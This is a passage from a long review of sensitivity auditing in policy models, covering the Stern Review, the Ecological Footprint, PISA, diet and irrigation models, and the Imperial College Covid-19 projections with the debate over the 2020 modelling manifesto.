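Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government concluded that early action on climate change would cost much less than the damage it prevented. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman, 2007), the review estimated that climate change would cost 11% of world output once rough values for health and the environment were included, and more than 14% if the climate proved more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected. Stern speculated that the loss might reach 20% if harm to poor countries were given more weight. Most economists' comparable estimates were much lower.

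Much of the argument was about the discount rate, which determines how much less a loss counts the later it comes. A loss of £1 million in 200 years' time counts as about £137,000 today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about £390 at 4%. The rate also changes how much other inputs matter. If the future loss turns out to be twice as large, an economist using 4% adds only about £390 to the estimated loss and may conclude that the size of the damage is unimportant, while one using 1% adds about £137,000. Neither would discover that the effect of the damage depends on the discount rate by changing one input at a time from their preferred starting values.

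In *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014) report that Stern's team and critics such as William Nordhaus, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe all varied single inputs in their rebuttals to each other. Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres audited the exchange in 2010 and concluded that this kind of sensitivity analysis had not helped either side support its case. In their later account of the audit, Saltelli and colleagues added that both sides had taken very uncertain numbers at face value and stretched a cost-benefit analysis over two centuries. Both sides therefore appeared to be using models to promote views they already held.

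The technical criticism is easy to check and hard to dispute, but the suggestion about motive is weaker. The Review's damage model drew 31 uncertain inputs from probability distributions, which suggests that the aim was not to hide uncertainty. *Whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a modeller's response to similar accusations, offers more ordinary explanations for a partial analysis, such as a shortage of computing power, time or statistical expertise.

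Dietz and Stern (2008) had already given part of the answer two years before the audit, in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*. They replied to earlier critics that formal models were only one of the Review's three lines of argument. The first and most important compared the physical risks of climate change, such as food and water shortages, with the cost of the technologies that would reduce them, a cost they likened to an insurance premium. Only the second used models that added all the damage into one figure, and the Review had warned strongly against taking those results literally. The third compared the costs and benefits of moving from one greenhouse gas target to a stricter one.

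A poor sensitivity analysis of the damage model cannot refute the case for action if that case doesn't rest on the model. But the insurance argument also depends on ranges. Dietz and Stern estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million would cost about 1% of world output, give or take three percentage points, and argued that the worst damage would far exceed the highest possible cost. The economist John Weyant thought the cost could reach 10%. Dietz and Stern rejected such estimates because the models behind them treated technical progress unrealistically or assumed badly designed policy. They may well be right, but the width of their range depends on which models they included.

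They also argued that a discount rate expresses an ethical view about future generations, and that economists should explore what follows from different views. This is a problem for anyone who treats the rate as one more uncertain input in a global analysis. A seepage rate has a true value that nobody knows, but two people who disagree about what they owe their descendants may both be certain. As with the power lines, they would learn more from separate results for each view than from an average.

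Anderson and colleagues showed that a global sensitivity analysis was feasible by applying one to Nordhaus's DICE, among the best-known models of climate and the economy. They computed the sensitivity measures from the runs of an ordinary Monte Carlo analysis. They knew of only three earlier studies that had tried anything similar on models of this kind, all with cruder measures, so Stern and his critics were following the normal practice of their field.

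### The Ecological Footprint

The Ecological Footprint compares the productive land and sea that people's consumption requires with the amount available, measuring both in global hectares, which are hectares of average productivity. The Global Footprint Network, which keeps the accounts, had found by the time of the audit that humanity's demand exceeded the planet's capacity by at least 50%. This result is best known through Earth Overshoot Day, the date each year by which humanity has supposedly used as much as the planet can regenerate in the whole year.

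Giampietro and Saltelli (2014), in *Footprints to nowhere*, doubted that a single precise number could capture anything as complex as sustainability. They also objected that the overshoot comes entirely from how the network handles carbon dioxide. The network converts emissions into the area of forest needed to absorb them. In 2008 this notional forest made up about 55% of the total footprint. If humanity was using 1.5 planets, carbon accounted for about 0.8 of a planet and everything else for about 0.7, which is within the limit. Cropland could not have shown an overshoot, because the network measures cropland's capacity by what farmers harvest.

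The result therefore depends heavily on how much carbon a hectare of forest absorbs. On the same rough figures, the total falls from 1.5 planets to about 1.1 if forests absorb twice as much as the network assumes, and rises to about 2.3 if they absorb half as much. In their 2022 review of six audits, Lo Piano and colleagues note that the network reports no margin of error for the planet's capacity, only a data-quality score for each country. They add that the network ignores the decline in absorption as forests age, and that the factors for converting one type of land into another are available only in a workbook that readers have to request. They also point out that a country that replaces a natural forest with a fast-growing plantation increases its measured capacity, even though it loses wildlife.

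The Footprint's makers replied in the same journal with *Footprint facts and fallacies* (Goldfinger and colleagues, 2014). They said that the critics had invented a different research question and then complained that the Footprint did not answer it, which they compared to criticising a greenhouse-gas inventory for failing to measure biodiversity. The accounts record what ecosystems produce in a given year under current farming methods. They do not estimate what untouched nature would produce, measure damage to ecosystems, predict the future or recommend policies. The makers argued that adding ecosystem fragility to the same index would require subjective weights and make the result almost impossible to interpret. Where data are unreliable, the network prefers to leave them out, so that nobody can dismiss the total as an exaggeration.

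This is a good answer to the plantation paradox, since an account of supply should rise when supply rises. A minister who uses the Footprint to guide forestry could still do harm, but that use isn't recommended in the accounts. The reply is less convincing on the size of the overshoot. Goldfinger and colleagues present the total as a minimum, which is true only if the network has been equally cautious about forests and carbon. The question they describe is also more modest than the claim that humanity has used up its annual budget by a particular date in summer.

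Other critics had reached similar conclusions without the seven rules. *Reply to the first systematic response by the Global Footprint Network* defends a separate eight-point criticism, and its abstract describes the objections from different authors and disciplines as accumulating and coherent. In 2016 Giampietro, Saltelli and the Footprint's makers published a joint paper. According to TABLE, a website about debates over food systems, it gave a critical and a supporting answer to each of ten questions.

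### PISA and the pupils who stayed away

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has tested 15-year-olds since 2000 in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). In the 2018 round, 79 countries took part. Education ministers take its league tables seriously. In May 2014, about eighty academics, parents, teachers and administrators published an open letter in *The Guardian* asking the OECD to skip the next round. Araujo, Saltelli and Schnepf, in *Do PISA data justify PISA-based education policy?* (2017), reviewed the arguments and then applied the seven rules of sensitivity auditing to PISA.

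The most solid finding concerns England, where weaker pupils were less likely to take the test in 2000 and 2003, so the national average came out too high. The error was two to three times the published standard error, which measures only chance variation from sampling pupils. A larger sample would reduce that variation but not the bias from absent pupils. Correcting for the bias would have moved England down three places in mathematics and two in science in 2003, and left its place in reading unchanged. England's scores seemed to fall in later rounds, which alarmed the public, but the apparent decline came mainly from more of the weaker pupils taking part and from changes in method.

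John Micklewright, Sylke Schnepf and Chris Skinner found this error in a conventional statistical study in 2012, without using the seven rules. Schnepf later helped to write the audit, which also raised other doubts. The OECD can drop questions that give odd results in more than ten countries, which may remove real differences between school systems. It also keeps some questions secret so that it can reuse them, and Araujo and colleagues say that outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the rankings from the raw data.

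They also object to how other people use the scores. A paper for the European Commission calculated that if every member state's PISA score rose by 25 points, the European Union's output would be 4% to 6% higher by 2090. The calculation assumes that better scores cause growth. PISA tests a different group of pupils each time, so it cannot check this assumption by following them into work. This is a fair criticism of the paper and of anyone at the Commission who relied on it, but not of the test.

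The OECD's replies came before the audit and addressed other critics. The OECD rejected the letter's charge that PISA encourages governments to look for quick fixes, and cited Germany and Poland as countries that had made steady progress. Araujo and colleagues respond that changes in which immigrant pupils took the test may explain part of Germany's improvement. A year before the letter, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's deputy director for education, defended the rankings in *Attacks on Pisa are entirely unjustified* (Tes, 2013). He noted that PISA reports give each country a range of possible ranks, and said the OECD had shown its results to be robust to the choice of questions. Two Danish statisticians had found wider ranges, but they used only one of 13 test booklets and, for some countries, as few as 250 pupils.

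Schleicher's point about ranges counts against the audit, because the OECD was already publishing them. Araujo and colleagues write that PISA's organisers report only the standard error, and suggest telling the public something like "the rank of country X could vary between five and twenty". Those figures only illustrate the wording, as the audit did not recalculate any ranking. However, a range that reflects only the choice of pupils and questions would not have revealed the problem with England's absentees. Saltelli asked in The Conversation's *International PISA tests show how evidence-based policy can go wrong* for a fuller analysis showing readers how far the ranks move when all the sources of error vary.

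The auditors complain that PISA treats education as a route to economic growth and neglects personal development. Gomendio (2023) instead criticises the OECD for assuming that its policy advice is sound and that PISA data alone can make that advice politically easier to follow. Even perfectly accurate rankings would not answer either objection.

### 438 million hectares

A 2016 study by Bahadur and colleagues estimated that better farming techniques and healthier diets could feed the world in 2050 with 438 million hectares less cultivated land. Lo Piano and colleagues object to reporting this estimate to three digits. They put the uncertainty in the current area of cultivated land at about 20%, or 1,000 million hectares, which is more than twice the projected reduction.

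The auditors' figures do not show that the saving could be zero. An uncertainty of 20% comes to 1,000 million hectares only if the total is 5,000 million, which is roughly all the world's farmland including pasture. Crops cover about a third of that. More importantly, an error in a total does not carry over in full to a difference between two totals. If the figures for today and 2050 are both 20% too low, the saving should be about 526 million hectares instead of 438 million, an error of 88 million. The two errors may not match so closely, and giving the saving to three digits is certainly too precise.

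The auditors' objections to the assumptions are more serious. They say the projections ignored diminishing returns (yields tend to fall as farmers extend cultivation) and several kinds of pressure on ecosystems. Either factor could reduce the saving by an amount that a margin of error on current farmland would not reveal. They also object that the study treats hunger as a technical problem, viewed from rich countries, and leaves out unequal power in the international food trade. Readers could not easily test any of this, because the study gave a single figure with no range and the model was not in an open repository.

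### Diet and disease

Governments use economic models to estimate how many illnesses a nutrition policy would prevent and how much money it would save. Many of these models are Markov chains, which divide a population into states such as healthy, ill and dead, and move people between them each year with set probabilities. Lo Piano and Robinson audited this literature in 2019 and found that most modellers chose Markov chains even though simpler methods were available, and rarely compared their results with those of the simpler methods.

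The most important assumptions are made before the Markov chain starts. For a tax on sugary drinks, for example, modellers must decide how much less people will drink, whether rich and poor will react alike, how strongly sugar affects each disease and how long the effect will last. The auditors found that modellers had often left such assumptions untested. Some had also narrowed the uncertainty about what people eat, or filled gaps in one country's data with figures from another without checking how much this affected the result. Lo Piano and colleagues report in their 2023 account that several studies did include a sensitivity analysis, but that the vast majority of these analyses varied one input at a time.

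The Joint Action on Nutrition and Physical Activity, a European project on childhood obesity, used a privately owned model that outsiders could not inspect. The owner may have had ordinary commercial reasons for keeping it closed. The results may have been sound, but a government that relied on them would have had no way of knowing.

### Models of water

Several research groups run global models that estimate how much water farmers take for irrigation, and the United Nations and the World Bank use the results. The models contain many sub-models and dozens of inputs and need a great deal of computing power. Arnald Puy and colleagues found in 2021 that a linear regression with one variable, the area of irrigated land, reproduced the models' estimates well.

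This result is the most impressive in the series because anyone with the data can repeat it. Part of it follows from arithmetic, since the water withdrawn equals the irrigated area times the water used per hectare. Suppose irrigated area differs between countries by up to a factor of a thousand and water use per hectare by up to a factor of five, with both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Area alone then accounts for about 95% of the variation, so a regression on area gives a good estimate of which countries use the most water. A government cannot use the regression to predict what will happen on the same fields if the climate gets hotter, which is one reason to build a large model. The regression is also fitted to the models' estimates, so it reproduces any error they share.

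Lo Piano and colleagues argue that all these models treat irrigation as an engineering problem in which crops, soil and weather determine how much water the fields need, and leave out what farmers know and do. The models may agree because they share this omission, yet modellers often run several side by side and take agreement as reassurance. The auditors judge the models more favourably on openness. Several groups have published their code, though often without comments or a manual.

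The same review covers models of coupled human and water systems, which represent people's behaviour as well as the flow of rivers. Such a model might represent a town where residents feel safe after a flood wall is built and then put more houses behind it. No accepted law describes how people behave in these systems, and the auditors say that modellers tend to compensate by adding more factors with little evidence behind them. The extra detail does not always matter much. In a Canadian model of land and water with 100 input factors, four determined most of the variation in the output.

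Ignoring uncertainty can also lead to bad practical advice. The review cites a 2020 study of how high American homeowners should raise their houses to avoid floods. Once the researchers allowed for uncertainty about floods, prices and how long a house would last, the best height changed drastically. The auditors praise modellers in this field for having begun to examine social and physical uncertainties together, but only two of the studies they cite ran a global sensitivity analysis covering both.

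### How much the audits prove

Lo Piano and colleagues chose their six cases from different fields to encourage people to use the method, and preferred subjects that mattered to policy or had attracted wide media coverage. They drew largely on earlier audits by themselves or their collaborators. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for teaching the checklist but does not test it well. All six cases failed on several rules, but nobody applied the same rules to models that experts consider sound, so there is no way to tell how often sound models would fail too. Nor did two independent teams audit the same model to see whether they agreed.

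The audits were also retrospective. Critics had been attacking PISA and the Footprint for years, and the auditors already knew the alleged weak points. In those cases the rules mainly helped to organise familiar complaints. The irrigation regression and the Canadian sensitivity analysis are stronger evidence because they rest on new calculations that could have given the opposite result.

None of this research compared audited models with similar unaudited ones, or followed a decision to see whether an audit had improved it. A proper test could use models whose forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Auditors who did not know the outcomes would score the models, and researchers would check whether low-scoring models had made worse forecasts. Independent work has so far supported parts of the method more than the whole. Anderson and colleagues used global sensitivity analysis without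 the other rules, and the Footprint's other critics worked from their own list of objections. The developers' 2023 account returned to PISA and nutrition.

### AIDS deaths in South Africa

Suspicion of a model can mislead the auditor, as an example from the 2012 paper shows. Saltelli and colleagues inferred from the implausible estimate of 250,000 South African AIDS deaths in 1999 that the epidemic might be less advanced than the United Nations had assumed, and suggested that the prospect of a global disaster gave modellers a chance to attract attention and funding.

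The 250,000 figure may well have been too high for 1999, but the conclusion about the epidemic was wrong. Registered deaths in South Africa rose from about 375,000 in 1999 to roughly 600,000 in 2006. Population growth and better registration account for only part of the increase, and many of the additional deaths were among young adults, the age group in which AIDS causes the most deaths.

The auditors relied on a second-hand account and had not examined the model themselves. One year's total was not enough for them to judge the epidemic; they also had to know who was dying, at what age and whether the number was rising. If a government had cut its AIDS budget in 2003 because the models looked exaggerated, it would have done so while deaths were still rising.

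## The 2020 manifesto and the pandemic models that prompted it

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted to slow the new coronavirus. They had known about the epidemic for less than three months. The British government sharply tightened its restrictions the same day (BusinessLIVE, *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls*, 2020). American officials at every level wanted models that would predict precisely how bad the epidemic would get (Quanta Magazine, *The hard lessons of modeling the coronavirus pandemic*, 2021).

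Andrea Saltelli spent that spring under lockdown, watching television news full of such projections. In *I would like modellers to be less ambitious in developing monster models*, an interview with Tarran (2023), he recalled that he and others thought people were too certain of the numbers. In June, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) published *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in *Nature*. The manifesto's 22 signatories included John Kay, Jerome Ravetz and Jeroen van der Sluijs. They addressed it to politicians and citizens as well as modellers. They argued that modellers should not claim more certainty than their models deserve, and that politicians should not use a model to escape responsibility for a decision.

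### The five principles

"Mind the assumptions" is mainly a demand for global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues argue that modellers often carry a model over from one use to another without noticing that its assumptions no longer make sense. Varying everything uncertain at once tends to reveal a much wider range of results than the modellers first stated. Three of the manifesto's 22 authors found this when their estimates of future irrigated land varied more than fivefold.

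Imperial's model was one such carry-over, which Ferguson and colleagues had adapted from a simulation of pandemic influenza. They set contacts per person in schools at twice the level elsewhere because that reproduced the share of children who had caught flu in past pandemics. The projected benefit of closing schools depended on whether children would spread the new virus as they spread flu, which nobody knew in March 2020.

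"Mind the hubris" is a warning that a more complex model can be worse, because the uncertainty of the added parameters can outweigh the gain in realism, as O'Neill conjectured. Yucca Mountain is the manifesto's extreme example. Saltelli and colleagues also mention HIV, for which a simple model based on promiscuity proved more reliable than a more complex one based on how often people had sex.

The manifesto's third example, the "superspreaders" who infect many others, is less convincing. It describes superspreading as a feature of Covid-19 that modellers had not anticipated, but Ferguson and colleagues had already allowed for it by drawing each person's infectiousness from a very uneven distribution (a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.25). In that distribution, the most infectious fifth of people account for about 80% of total infectiousness.

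The third principle, "mind the framing", is based on the claim that a model's results partly reflect its developers' interests, training and biases. The US Army Corps of Engineers used a model of shoreline erosion called GENESIS to support cost-benefit assessments of beach preservation projects. The calculation could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well replenishing the beach would work, and anyone who favoured a project could easily adjust the calculation to show a benefit. Saltelli and colleagues say a fairer assessment would have considered extreme storms, which cause most of the erosion.

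Saltelli and colleagues also criticise the value of a statistical life, roughly the cost of averting one death, for making political decisions look technical. If a ministry sets this value at £2 million, a safety measure costing £1 billion is worthwhile when it saves more than 500 lives. At £1 million, it has to save more than 1,000. The ministry's choice of value can therefore determine the decision before anyone has studied the measure. They want modellers to state such values openly, involve the people affected and publish plain-language versions of their models. They cite flood forecasting and fisheries management as fields where some modellers already do this.

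Saltelli put the argument more personally to Tarran. People who can work at home on a laptop are not much affected by an epidemic, he said, while closing a factory can ruin the workers who depend on it, and modellers mostly belong to the first group. Ferguson and colleagues applied the same average reductions in contact to all households, so their results could not show this difference. They did say that they had left out ethical and economic effects and that suppressing the virus would have enormous social and economic costs, so a minister who read the report would have known that someone else had to estimate those costs.

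"Mind the consequences" is about the effects of publishing a number. A striking figure can draw attention away from other estimates and concerns, and Saltelli and colleagues note that employment and civil liberties could not simply be plugged into a Covid model. One of their examples is a World Health Organization forecast of up to 190,000 deaths in Africa. It came from a scenario in which the modellers raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each, although they had no reason to think all ten were equally uncertain.

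A 10% change in each input can also move the result by very different amounts. If a model multiplies ten probabilities together, raising each by 10% multiplies the result by 2.6, but if it averages them, the result rises by only 10%. In either case, the scenario is only one extreme combination of the possible inputs, and Saltelli and colleagues are right that nobody should read it as a prediction.

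The final principle, "mind the unknowns", is that experts should admit ignorance. Saltelli and colleagues complain that governments were caught unprepared when economists admitted that their models, by design, could not have predicted the last recession. They praise the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question".

Most of this was already in the seven rules of sensitivity auditing.

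| Principle in 2020 | Closest rules in 2012 | What the manifesto adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mind the assumptions | 2, 4 and 7 | A warning about models borrowed from other fields |
| Mind the hubris | 1 | Complexity as a cause of error, as well as a way to impress people |
| Mind the framing | 5 and 6 | Plain-language versions of the model |
| Mind the consequences | 3 | The effect of a number after publication |
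| Mind the unknowns | None | Permission to give no number at all |

The sensitivity auditing rules suit an auditor better than the manifesto does, because an auditor can work through them one by one. Unlike the manifesto, they also cover chains of models and people who exaggerate uncertainty. A tobacco company or a politician who wanted to delay a lockdown could have used the manifesto's advice to "acknowledge ignorance" to support their case.

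### What the 510,000 depended on

The projection is easier to examine as a rough formula:

D = N × a × f

where D is the number of deaths, N is the population, a is the share of people who catch the virus and f is the share of infected people who die. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and Ferguson and colleagues expected 81% of them to catch the virus and 0.9% of those to die. Multiplying these gives about 470,000, close to the 510,000 from the full simulation.

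Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic. They also assumed that the government would impose no controls and that people would not change their behaviour of their own accord, which they called unlikely. The assumption about behaviour made the total too high as a forecast. The total also left out any extra deaths that would follow if hospitals were overwhelmed, which made it too low.

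Saltelli and colleagues complain that "510,000" implies an accuracy of two significant digits. The only uncertainty analysis behind it varied one parameter, the number of people each case infects, from 2.0 to 2.6, which gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths. But the report also gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the share of infected people who die. Deaths are proportional to this share, so simple arithmetic shows that the total could have been anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000, a range four times as wide.

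Another modelling paper, published in evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), projected 53 million infections and 2.7 million deaths in a population of 66 million if the epidemic ran unchecked. The share of people infected, 80%, was almost the same as Imperial's, but the deaths imply that about 5% of infected people would die. Almost all of the fivefold gap in projected deaths therefore comes from deaths per infection.

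The headline figure was too precise, but the case for stronger measures did not depend on its exact value and was much less sensitive to the model's assumptions. Ferguson and colleagues found that even the best plan for slowing the epidemic without stopping it would require at least eight times as many critical-care beds as Britain could provide. If the disease were less than half as severe, at the bottom of their range, the country would still need more than three times as many beds as it had. They also reported that their comparison of policies remained valid for infection fatality rates from 0.25% to 1%.

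Journalists did not always repeat the false precision. BusinessLIVE wrote of "more than half a million" deaths with no mitigating measures. *Covid-19's known unknowns*, a later article about false certainty in the pandemic, recommends nearly the same wording. It also points out that people quoting the projection had switched between Great Britain and the United Kingdom, which alone changes the figure by well over 10,000 deaths. Saltelli and colleagues made this slip in the manifesto. They also gave the condition as "if no steps are taken to mitigate the pandemic", without mentioning the assumption that people would carry on as normal.

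### Six thousand runs of CovidSim

The Royal Society later commissioned a team led by Peter Coveney, a chemist and computer scientist at University College London, to test CovidSim, Imperial's simulation. According to Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020), the team found 940 parameters in the code and ran it 6,000 times on a supercomputer. Many parameters, such as those for vaccination, were irrelevant to the scenarios being studied. With advice from the Imperial modellers, Coveney's team tested 60 and kept the 19 that affected the results most.

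Coveney's team examined two scenarios in which Britain locked down. It did not examine the scenario with no controls, so its results do not correct the figure of 510,000 deaths. In the stricter lockdown scenario, restrictions began when 60 people a week were entering intensive care. Ferguson and colleagues had projected 8,700 deaths for this scenario. When Coveney's team varied the model's inputs, the average was about 15,000 deaths, and more than 40,000 was possible.

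Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before an infected person isolated. In March 2020 the modellers could only guess at the last two, because they depended on how people would behave.

Coveney's team also measured how much the simulation amplified uncertainty. In the stricter scenario, the standard deviation averaged about 20% of the mean for the inputs and was about 61% of the mean for the projected deaths, roughly three times as much. In the looser scenario, it was twice as much for the deaths as for the inputs.

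Any model of exponential growth would amplify errors in a similar way, so the amplification doesn't imply a defect in the code. If cases double every 3 days, they grow about 1,000-fold in 30 days. If they double every 3.3 days, they grow about 550-fold. Overestimating the doubling time by 10% therefore nearly halves the result. Simplifying the model would not remove this amplification, which is a reason to publish a range.

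Coveney told Nature that the Imperial team had overestimated how far a lockdown would reduce deaths. By the report's figures, the stricter lockdown would have prevented 98% of the 510,000 projected deaths. That share falls to 97% with Coveney's average death toll, and to 92% with a toll of 40,000. The error was large for planning hospital capacity or funerals, but it made little difference to the choice between a lockdown and no action.

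Even the wider range did not cover what happened. Britain locked down a week later than any of the modelled scenarios assumed, and the epidemic had probably started earlier than Ferguson and colleagues thought. Coveney's team had treated both timings as fixed features of the scenario, so a careful global analysis of the 19 inputs could not reveal the error. The analysis at Yucca Mountain had missed the cracks for the same reason, because nobody had included them.

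### Why more detail can make predictions worse

A model with more parameters can fit past data better and still predict worse, because it may fit the random errors in the data as well as the trend. Suppose a quantity follows a straight line, and someone has measured it at ten evenly spaced times with a typical error of 1 unit. A straight line fitted to the measurements will miss most of them slightly, but its forecast for the eleventh time will typically be off by about 0.7 units. A curve with ten parameters can pass through all ten measurements, but its forecast will typically be off by about 430 units.

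When statisticians have enough data, they can guard against this by penalising extra parameters or by holding back some measurements to test the forecast. Early in an epidemic they have few measurements to hold back, and the situation may change anyway. According to a commentary on a Covid-19 model (Physics, 2020), the parameter values that reproduce past data are not necessarily the ones needed for the future.

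Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, studied models that nobody can check against data. They argue that a model's nominal number of parameters matters less than its "effective dimensions", which they measure in two ways. One is the number of influential parameters, those with a total sensitivity index above 0.05. The other is the highest order of interaction needed to explain 99% of the variance in the result. The order is two, for example, if the analyst has to include interactions between pairs of parameters but not larger groups.

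Puy and colleagues tested the idea on more than two million artificial models, built by randomly combining 13 types of equation. Models with more parameters and higher-order interactions generally gave a wider spread of results. They also added stages to a standard model of nuclear waste. One parameter was influential when the model covered only the waste, two when it included the barrier around the waste, five when it included the surrounding rock, and six when it included the plants, animals and people beyond. Uncertainty grew at every stage, most of all when they added the rock. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the barrier, which a model can estimate fairly well, instead of the dose that people receive.

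Puy and colleagues found a similar pattern in three models of Covid-19. The model with several vaccination strategies gave less certain results than the two simpler ones. But adding basic vaccination to the simplest model hardly changed the uncertainty, and they acknowledge that extra parameters do not automatically increase it.

Whether they do depends largely on how the parts combine. If a result is the product of several independent factors, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the relative uncertainty of the result is 20% with one factor, 47% with five and 69% with ten. If the result is the sum of ten equal, independent parts with the same relative uncertainty, the errors partly cancel and the uncertainty of the total falls to about 6%. Long causal chains behave more like the product. A forecast of a country's hospital admissions that adds up separate regional forecasts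 may behave more like the sum, as long as the regions' errors are independent.

A wider range of results also doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. A model without vaccination may give a narrow range only because its makers left out something uncertain and important. Puy and colleagues could measure the spread of results but not their distance from the truth, because they chose models with no data to compare them with. Their paper therefore supports a weaker claim than the manifesto's claim that predictions "typically become less accurate" as modellers add phenomena. Puy and colleagues accept that detail can be useful for exploring a theory, and describe their position as "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful". *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to useless scientific predictions*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, concludes more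 boldly that the burden of proof now lies with modellers who claim that detail improves accuracy.

CovidSim does not fully support either side. It had 940 parameters, but only a few of them mattered much, and interactions accounted for at most about a fifth of the variance. Measured by effective dimensions, the model was far simpler than it looked. But the other 900 or so parameters still made the code harder to inspect.

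*Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2022) reports that CovidSim's code has about 15,000 lines, written over some 13 years. It cites an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines, which would mean 15 to 375 errors in CovidSim. Most errors in a program are harmless, and Coveney's team reproduced the March results exactly on one cloud computing system, though not on a Linux machine. However, even an exact reproduction can repeat a mistake in the original calculation.

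Large models are also slow. Testing one input at ten evenly spaced values takes ten runs, but testing every combination of six such inputs takes a million. Random sampling needs far fewer, but even a few thousand runs are impractical if each takes days. Puy and colleagues suggest that detailed models may seem more accurate partly because their size makes it hard to show that they aren't.

### Weather forecasts

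Weather models are among the largest in science, and their forecasts are good. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the success to testing millions of forecasts against reality. If a new description of clouds makes the forecasts worse, forecasters can see the mistake within weeks, so they can keep the detail that helps and remove the rest. They also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results to estimate how uncertain the forecast is.

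Tim Palmer, a climate physicist who pioneered this technique, drew a lesson from CovidSim that was the opposite of the manifesto's. He told Nature that reliable pandemic projections would require many runs on the most powerful computers, and called for an international organisation to coordinate the work. By November 2020, Neil Ferguson's group was instead using a simpler model that it could run several times a week, which made it easier to fit new data and allow for uncertainty.

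Palmer's comparison has limits. A weather forecaster can test forecasts hundreds of times a year, while a pandemic modeller has only a few waves to test against, each with a different variant and different rules. Unlike weather forecasts, pandemic projections can also change the outcome they predict, because people who hear that half a million may die will stay at home. More computing power would solve neither problem. The argument for detail is stronger for forecasts a week or two ahead, which modellers can check quickly, than for projections of a whole epidemic. *Learning from weather and climate science to prepare for a future pandemic* makes the more modest point that modellers paid too little attention to measuring and communicating uncertainty.

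Some later pandemic projections could be checked against what happened. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, by Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, examines two reports by SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, SAGE projected a peak of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day in England if restrictions stayed as they were. Restrictions did not change, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. Streicher and colleagues had made their own estimate at the time by adjusting figures from Gauteng, the South African province where Omicron had already peaked. Their worst case was equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England.

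SAGE had relied on two detailed simulations of how the virus spreads. Streicher and colleagues calculate that the upper limit of SAGE's projections implied that 60% of hospital patients would die, compared with 16% in the previous wave. A comparison with that wave would have exposed the problem. Their analysis calls for caution because they picked two episodes where they knew the projections had been poor, and they are comparing SAGE's work with their own. They don't recommend replacing complex models with simple ones. Simple models that extend current trends are useful for short-term forecasts, while detailed simulations are better for estimating what a new policy would do. Advisers who use both can investigate when the two disagree.

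### Objections to the manifesto

Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 deaths if Britain introduced no controls. Britain then introduced controls, so the actual death toll cannot show whether that figure was right. Ferguson nevertheless believed by July 2020 that events had vindicated him, according to Cowley (2020) in *Neil Ferguson*. Modellers can fairly ask critics to quote the condition along with the number. The Institute for Government's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* includes a similar complaint about a later SAGE figure, which people took for a prediction even though it was the top of a range.

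Streicher and colleagues argue that this defence no longer works once the condition comes true, because the projection then becomes a forecast and its makers have to answer for it. Modellers have made the distinction hard to follow by defining "projection" in different ways. In Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic*, the statistician Thomas House explains that a projection shows what will happen in the next week or two if things carry on as they are. For Streicher and colleagues, it shows what would happen in a given scenario, which may never occur.

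Urgency excuses some omissions better than others. Ferguson accepted most of Coveney's points but told Nature that his team "just weren't in a position to do that in March". When Tarran put this objection to Saltelli, he partly agreed. He said the situation was urgent, but "it's always urgent", and people also use urgency to justify poor work. Ferguson's team could not have finished a global analysis of 19 inputs, with thousands of runs on a supercomputer, before the government had to act. It could still have given a range based on the share of infected people who die, because the report already contained the necessary figures.

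Refusing to give a number can also mislead. British planners had been using an estimate of demand for critical-care beds that was half the one Imperial reached in March. If Ferguson and colleagues had told ministers that no reliable figure existed, the old estimate would probably have stayed in use, with its hidden assumptions. Saltelli and colleagues do not ask for an end to quantification, and Fauci refused only one question. But the manifesto gives no guidance on when an expert should refuse and when a rough figure would be better. In March 2020, an expert could honestly have said "several hundred thousand deaths, and far more patients than the hospitals can treat", and that would have been enough to act on.

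In July 2021, SAGE projected that daily hospital admissions would peak between 100 and 10,000 after England lifted its restrictions. The actual peak, around 1,000, fell within that range, but Streicher and colleagues point out that the range was too wide for anyone to plan with. Disclosing uncertainty fully, as the manifesto requires, will sometimes produce ranges like this, and a government must then choose a policy on other grounds, such as how easily it could reverse a mistake.

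Few modellers seem to have objected to the manifesto when it appeared. According to UOC's *How to build more useful mathematical models for society* (2020), it attracted about 1,000 supportive tweets and some criticism from professionals, though much less criticism than Saltelli had expected. Several pandemic modellers have since made similar complaints about their own field. McCabe, Kont and colleagues, including Ferguson, wrote in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models* (2021) that modellers often communicate uncertainty poorly. Hellewell (2021) complained that most predictions had received little scrutiny, leaving others to notice when case numbers were far below them. He also blamed newspapers serving employers opposed to lockdowns for part of the hostility to modelling.

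## Official guidance and how far modellers follow it

Sensitivity auditing reached European guidance early, partly because Saltelli, who helped write its seven rules, worked at the time for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission's handbook for officials now mentions the method, and Saltelli co-wrote two of the three works on uncertainty in the handbook's reading list. Methods often spread this way in large organisations, but the endorsement is not entirely independent.

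### The academies' report

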